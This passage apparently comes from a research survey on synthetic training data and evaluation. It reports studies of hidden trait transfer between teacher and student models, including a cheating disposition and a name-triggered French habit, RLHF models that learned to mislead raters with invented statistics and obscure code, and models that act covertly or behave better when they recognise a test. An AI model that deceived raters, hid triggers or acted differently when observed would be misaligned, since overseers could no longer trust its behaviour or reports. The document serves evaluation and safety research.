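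Hidden transfer was therefore probably minor in the LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT belongs to a different model family. It is a greater concern when a model writes training text for a copy of itself, as in Constitutional AI and some of the fact-checked self-training, or when a developer trains a new assistant on text from an older one with the same base model.

### A dispute about the training method

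Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how many independent directions of change the addition can contain. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. They found no transfer when they trained all the parameters, and neither did Blank and colleagues. If the effect depended on LoRA, developers could avoid it by training the whole model.

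Feng and colleagues dispute this. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats, a student with rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly.

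That result means the effect is not confined to LoRA, and a small trial may miss transfer that a larger dataset would produce. The exact rates are less informative because Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would choose the learning rate for other reasons and might see less transfer.

### Skills, cheating and facts

Dubiński and colleagues tested harder traits than a favourite animal. When teacher and student were copies of the same Qwen model, training the student on a letter-counting teacher's answers, which were unrelated to counting letters, raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. With LoRA restricted to one type of layer, accuracy reached 59.8%. The original model could already count letters, though unreliably, so this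 may be another case of training drawing out an existing ability.

To test a skill the student could not already have, the researchers used a small neural network with random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this mapping. It then wrote word lists and answers to unrelated requests, and the researchers removed any that contained digits or words from the task.

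The teacher's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.92, meaning they explained 92% of the variation in the correct outputs. A student trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the written text scored 0.00. It had learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model almost never did, but not what those numbers should be.

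Neither task tested facts about the world. The theorem allows for facts to transfer, since $L$ could measure knowledge of birthdays, but it guarantees no minimum gain. The random network task is the closer of the two to a test of facts, because a student can't work out the network's outputs from what it already knows, just as it can't work out a stranger's birthday. A single steering vector is also unlikely to hold thousands of unrelated dates. So there is little reason to expect a student to learn a teacher's facts from text that doesn't state them.

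Dispositions seem to transfer more easily. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists then played a chess test that a model can win only by cheating. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. The students' behavior got worse, and the style of the training text can't explain it.

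The researchers also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the numbers it generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and never on prompts with a male name or no name.

The main chess and French results relied on the teacher's probabilities, which are available to a company that trains on its own model's output but not to someone with only the text. With written numbers alone, passing on the French habit took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and its rate peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know how often such transfer happens in commercial training.

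### Detection and prevention

A developer who read every list in the chess experiment would have found nothing to remove. Reading and filtering can catch a false claim or a bad rule, but finding none is not evidence that a student will be aligned. The student's alignment also depends on the teacher's dispositions, especially if both start from the same model.

Other methods may detect information in the text that a reader can't. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to approximately recover the teacher's instruction from the training data. The method worked even on datasets that did not change the student, so the numbers can contain information about the instruction that does not affect the student.

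Tests of the finished student can also miss a trait. Nief and colleagues trained students with a prompt that called them ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the students mentioned wolves, the teacher's preference, in 97.9% of answers about a favourite animal, compared with 0.9% when the prompt called them Qwen. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used 30 colours, a student's preference sometimes shifted more towards a different colour than towards the one the teacher preferred.

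Some countermeasures work only if the developer already knows the trait. One of them, inoculation prompting, adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains. Yanagisawa and colleagues instead add a penalty that requires no such knowledge:

$$\mathcal L(\theta;t)=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda(t)\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}(\theta_0\,\|\,\theta)$$

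The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. Its weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 during the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

With number lists, the penalty cut the average gain in the animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2. With worked answers to mathematics problems, it cut the gain from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the improvement in mathematics shrank only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers were less reliable. Applying the penalty only at the end of training also worked less well than applying it early.

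Feng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They found that keeping a model close to its starting point can strengthen transfer, whether by penalizing the size of parameter changes or by using a larger $\beta$ in direct preference optimization on pairs selected to carry a bias. The results may differ because Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty acts directly on the student's predictions of the teacher's text. It discourages the small differences that carry the trait. A limit on parameter changes still lets the student match those differences by the simplest available change, which may be to adopt the preference itself. This doesn't explain the result for $\beta$, which also keeps a model's outputs close to the original's, and neither study compared these penalties on the same data.

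Yanagisawa and colleagues tested their penalty only on animal preferences and a habit of answering in French, which is the more serious gap for alignment. They tried to pass on misalignment but could not do so reliably in their models, so they could not test whether the penalty prevents it.

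## Benchmarks that separate accuracy and alignment from style

Developers can't learn everything about a model from its training text, so they also need to test the finished model. The most common test is a preference rating, which made the imitation models of 2023 look nearly as good as ChatGPT. In 2024, researchers looked more closely at what influences these ratings, both from LLM judges and from people.

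### What raters respond to

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examines Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The researchers asked the judge to score each answer for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Across the models tested, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This alone is weak evidence of bias towards style, because the judge's overall verdict may have influenced its style scores.

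The researchers got more direct evidence by deliberately damaging the best model's answers. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone, the best model's score fell by 96%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. These amounts of damage aren't equal, because sarcasm affects every sentence and a changed fact may affect only one. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, chosen to save money, and a stronger judge might have caught more of the errors. Still, a benchmark is a poor measure of accuracy if getting an important fact wrong lowers the score so little.

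Feuer and colleagues then combined 19 existing tests with known answers, about 152,000 questions in all, and used them to compare three fine-tuned models before and after training on preference pairs. One model's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 18.0% to 40.8%, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8 and its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9. The other two models also won more comparisons, but their world knowledge scores fell by 1.0 and 1.8 points and their safety scores rose much less.

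*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are harder to mislead than a judge model, especially when they have the evidence in front of them. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, works like the second stage of Constitutional AI but uses people's ratings. The study applied it to two 7-billion-parameter models, a Llama 2 model that answered questions from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY and a programming model.

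For the reading task, 35 people saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two options, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which option was right, and earned twice as much for a correct decision. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted as right, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

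| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' real accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought to run. The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort.

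When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often, so the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning. The main limitation is that the reading task was already too hard for the raters. Before RLHF, they were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People with more time or expertise would probably do better, but developers testing whether synthetic data has taught a model something often have to rely on raters who can't easily check its answers.

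### Newer judges

LLM judges have improved since 2024, but not enough to remove the problem. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from published papers and had a model rewrite each in 15 ways. Some rewrites changed only the wording, such as by adding confident or visionary language, while others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. The most useful test checked whether a judge scored a sound idea in plain words above a weak one in impressive words. Four general-purpose judges did so 55% of the time on average, and telling them to allow for style raised this only to 57%.

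Results varied widely around the average. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters picked the sound idea at least 85% of the time in every setting, while Llama 3.1 8B never did so more than 25% of the time. Because ties also count as failures, a low result doesn't always mean that the judge was swayed by style. A judge specialised in reviewing papers failed every comparison in one setting, where it gave nearly everything the same score.

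None of those judges was among the strongest available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* covers stronger ones, and reports that six frontier judges were about 89% accurate on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. On pairs about safety, their accuracy was only 68%. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

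$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Six judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.88 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from one company. Adding five weaker open models, which made different errors, raised the number to 3.83. Agreement among several leading models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and adding judges doesn't help if they all prefer the same style.

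### Correcting a ranking for style

Public rankings have tried to deal with style statistically. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The method it introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) is called style control. It models the chance that model A beats model B as

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z_{AB}\big)$$

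where $\beta$ is each model's strength, $z_{AB}$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each difference. The features are the answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold phrases. For length, the difference is relative:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equal (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). The method then rescales each feature to make the weights comparable, fits $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to all the votes at once, and uses only $\beta$ for the ranking.

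In 2024, Arena's style control gave length a weight of 0.249 and the other three style features weights of at most 0.031. At that weight for length, if two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation should win about 56% of the votes. Correcting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe an extension that adds emoji and emotional tone.

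The correction for style can also remove differences in quality. If a longer answer wins because it is more complete, the formula counts part of its quality as style. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of written reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

The adjustment can also remove too little, since $\gamma$ covers only features that someone has chosen to count. Confidence, flattery and invented statistics can all win votes, and counting headers doesn't detect them. $\beta$ still measures voters' preferences, so if voters can't tell that an answer is false, adjusting for length won't reveal it. The reading model that learned to mislead its raters could therefore keep most of its advantage.

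In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The adjusted ranking agreed less well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, though it should have agreed better if the adjustment had isolated quality. Among the 38 models that also had a score on the index, the rank correlation fell from 0.72 before any adjustment to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

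The difference between the unadjusted and formatting-adjusted rankings is within the margin of error, so the data don't show that the correction makes a ranking better or worse. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and point out that only an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Short questions that a model may decline

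Tests with known answers don't depend on a rater's taste, but they can reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks count only correct answers. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, a guess scores 0.1 points on average under this system, while "I don't know" scores zero. Training for high scores therefore teaches the model to guess.

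The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays off only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always gives a better expected score than abstaining. With $\lambda=1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda=3$, only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to change their scoring, because they doubt that adding separate hallucination tests will be enough. They seem right about the incentives, but separate tests are still useful to a researcher who wants to know how training on a dataset affected a model.

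SimpleQA, which appeared earlier as a test of distilled models, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its questions had defects, including incorrect reference answers and 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, checking conflicting sources and balancing the topics. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. For $c$ correct answers and $t$ attempts on $N$ questions, this simplifies to

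$$F=\frac{2c}{N+t}$$

Attempting one more question, with probability $p$ of being right, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so guessing raises the score $F$ whenever $p>F/2$. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score when the test came out in September 2025, at 55.6%. At that level, guessing helps whenever the chance of being right is above about 28%, so the score penalises wild guesses but still rewards some that are probably wrong.

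The researchers also favoured questions that three particular models had all got wrong, which makes those models look worse than others with equal knowledge. Wrong answers can also be hard to distinguish from declined ones. When one model replied that it could find no footballer with the given name, the automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts on whether this was an attempt. Such cases matter for any claim that training taught a model to abstain.

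AA-Omniscience has a stricter score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model that declining is better than a wrong answer. The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

$$100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

which is the case $\lambda=1$, with partly correct answers counting as zero. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39%. From the published rates, Claude gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these scores show how hard the test was at launch and not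 what current models can do.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. A subtler weakness is that the index measures what a model does when told that not answering is better than answering wrongly, an instruction most users never give. To learn whether synthetic data made a model more willing to admit ignorance in ordinary use, a researcher would also have to run the questions without that instruction.

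### Longer answers and supplied documents

Short questions are easy to grade, but users often ask for explanations and biographies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether progress on short answers carries over to long ones. FActScore, the checker behind much of the fact-checked training described earlier, splits long answers into single claims. If answer $i$ makes $T_i$ claims and the reference text supports $S_i$ of them, the score for $n$ answers is

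$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{S_i}{T_i}$$

Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims gives 100% to an answer with one safe claim and 90% to one with 27 supported claims out of 30, so a fair report also includes the number of supported claims. Neither number measures relevance, and a model can pad an answer with true statements about something else. Later methods search the web instead of relying on one Wikipedia article, or compare the answer with a checklist of facts it should contain. A claim may still count as unsupported only because the source doesn't cover it. People who checked the answers by hand found a smaller gain on medical questions than FActScore had shown.

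Grounded tests give the model a document and a request, and a judge decides whether the document supports the answer. This is the right test for a model that will summarise contracts or answer questions about a manual, but the model needs no stored knowledge, so a good result doesn't show that it knows more. The result also depends on the judge reading carefully. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues which found that judges of citations accept claims the cited passage doesn't justify. That error favours fluent answers that stray slightly from the source.

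*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes both a grounded test and a memory test. For the memory test, the researchers collected questions on subjects that many users ask about, kept those that were hard for models, and required Wikipedia to support every answer. The Wikipedia requirement makes the answers checkable, but training on rewritten Wikipedia articles, as in *It's All Training* or Active Reading, may cover the tested facts, in which case the test is no longer held out.

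*HalluWorld* avoids this problem because no training text could describe its simulated world in advance. For the same reason, its 2026 hallucination rates aren't comparable with scores on tests of factual recall.

### One hundred questions, two kinds of improvement

These measures can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. An assistant is asked 100 factual questions. It gets 40 right and 50 wrong, and declines 10. Its developer trains two new versions on different synthetic data. The cautious version gets the same 40 right but only 20 wrong, and declines 40. The polished version gives the same facts as the original in better prose.

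| Measure | Original | Cautious version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 40, 50, 10 | 40, 20, 40 | 40, 50, 10 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 44% | 67% | 44% |
| SimpleQA score $F$ | 42% | 50% | 42% |
| Right minus wrong | −10 | +20 | −10 |

Accuracy does not reflect the cautious version's improvement, even though a user who relies on its answers will now be wrong a third of the time instead of more than half.

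Suppose that raters prefer the polished version to the original in 70% of comparisons. On Arena's scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, it would stand

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 147$$

points above the original. If its answers are longer by one standard deviation, style control with the 2024 weight would reduce the gap to about 104 points, which still predicts a win rate of 64%. The rest of the gap would come from tone, order and confidence, which the correction doesn't count. A developer who looked only at the ranking would release the polished version and might never notice the cautious one.

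Right minus wrong can also mislead. Suppose another version of the assistant declines a random third of the questions that the original answered. It would get about 27 right and 33 wrong, which improves the score from −10 to about −7. But this version is no better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly, and its precision is still 44%. Any model with a negative score can raise it by answering fewer questions. All 30 of the answers that the cautious version withheld were wrong, which is evidence that it learned something.

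### What an alignment test needs

Factual tests can be scored against an answer key, but alignment tests have to establish why a model behaved well. Good behaviour may come from the intended value, a memorised example, a general tendency to refuse, or a response to signs that the model is being observed.

To rule out memorised examples, a test has to use situations that differ from the training text, and it helps to vary how much they differ. The easiest test changes only the wording, a harder one applies the same value in another field, and the hardest uses a different kind of task. OpenAI used the second kind when it trained a model on health scenarios and tested it on other subjects, but Tice and colleagues' held-out questions stayed close to the training documents.

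The value also has to conflict with something the model has a reason to pursue, such as profit, a high score or a user's approval. Raising the incentive in steps, as in the voyage study, gives more information than a single case. Each set of conflicts needs matching cases in which the tempting action is permitted, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Tests of honesty should also compare the model's answers with those it gives without pressure, as MASK does, so that ignorance doesn't count as lying.

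An alignment test has to record what a model does, because the voyage experiments showed that a model's actions can differ greatly from its stated values. Apollo Research's suite for covert actions, the agentic misalignment test, and programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating all do this. A developer needs several such tests, because scores on different ones hardly correlate.

Awareness of being tested is the hardest problem. Let $q$ be the share of test cases that a model recognises as tests, and let $r_{\text{aware}}$ and $r_{\text{unaware}}$ be its rates of bad behaviour when it does and doesn't recognise them. The measured rate is

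$$r=q\,r_{\text{aware}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of cases after anti-scheming training. If it had recognised 90% of the cases as tests and never acted covertly in those, its rate in the remaining cases would have been 4%. These values of $q$ and $r_{\text{aware}}$ are hypothetical, but they show why researchers need to estimate both.

Reading the model's written reasoning gives a rough estimate of $q$, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The OpenAI studies described earlier also used two other checks, comparing the model's behaviour with and without awareness of being tested and taking prompts from real conversations.

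Measuring rare failures also takes many trials. If a model behaves well in all of $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, which would mean many failures for an assistant with millions of users. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials, and they need to cover different scenarios, because a result from one scenario may not hold for others.

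### A protocol for testing synthetic data

No single experiment described so far meets all these requirements. One that did could proceed as follows:

1. Start from one base model and fine-tune it briefly on the formats of the tests. Measure what it knows by asking each factual question many times, as Gekhman and colleagues did.
2. Train one copy on the synthetic data in question and another on the same number of tokens of ordinary human text. If the data came from source documents, train a further copy on the documents themselves.
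3. Train a style-only control. Take the starting model's own answers to the training prompts and have the teacher rewrite them in its usual style without changing any claim. This copy sees the teacher's tone, length and formatting but not its facts or judgments.
4. Repeat each training run several times with different random seeds.
5. Test all the copies on facts from the training text in new wording, on facts absent from it, on invented subjects that no model can know, and on conflicts between a trained value and an incentive. Record right, wrong and declined answers separately, and record actions as well as statements.

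The style-only control is the most important part and the hardest to build. Rewriting for style can change what an answer claims, as it may have done with the warm answers, so someone has to compare the rewritten answers with the originals. The teacher should also come from a different model family from the student, to make hidden transfer of traits less likely.

The margin of error also depends on the number of questions. At 40% accuracy, it is about 10 points either way with 100 questions and about 2 points with 2,000. Comparing the copies question by question narrows it further.

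The table gives the result that each hypothesis predicts, compared with the style-only control. A dash means no difference.

| What the data changed | Facts in the training text | Other facts | Invented subjects | Conflicts of value and incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only style | – | – | – | – |
| New knowledge | More right answers | – | – | – |
| Better use of stored knowledge | More right answers where the starting model was sometimes right | The same pattern | – | – |
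| Willingness to admit ignorance | Fewer wrong answers | Fewer wrong answers | Declines more often | – |
| Readiness to guess | Fewer declined answers | More wrong answers | Declines less often | – |
| Values | – | – | – | Better statements and actions, in tests and in realistic use |
| Stated values only | – | – | – | Better statements, same actions |
| Behaviour in tests only | – | – | – | Better actions only when the case looks like a test |

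The table has no column for preference ratings because a model could win more comparisons under any of these hypotheses. Ratings are still worth collecting, since a successful model has to be one people want to use, but they can't be used to distinguish between the hypotheses.

A real dataset will often match several rows. For example, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may add knowledge but also make the model more likely to guess. On a benchmark that mixes taught facts with others, the gain and the loss could cancel in the average, so the training would appear to have had no effect.
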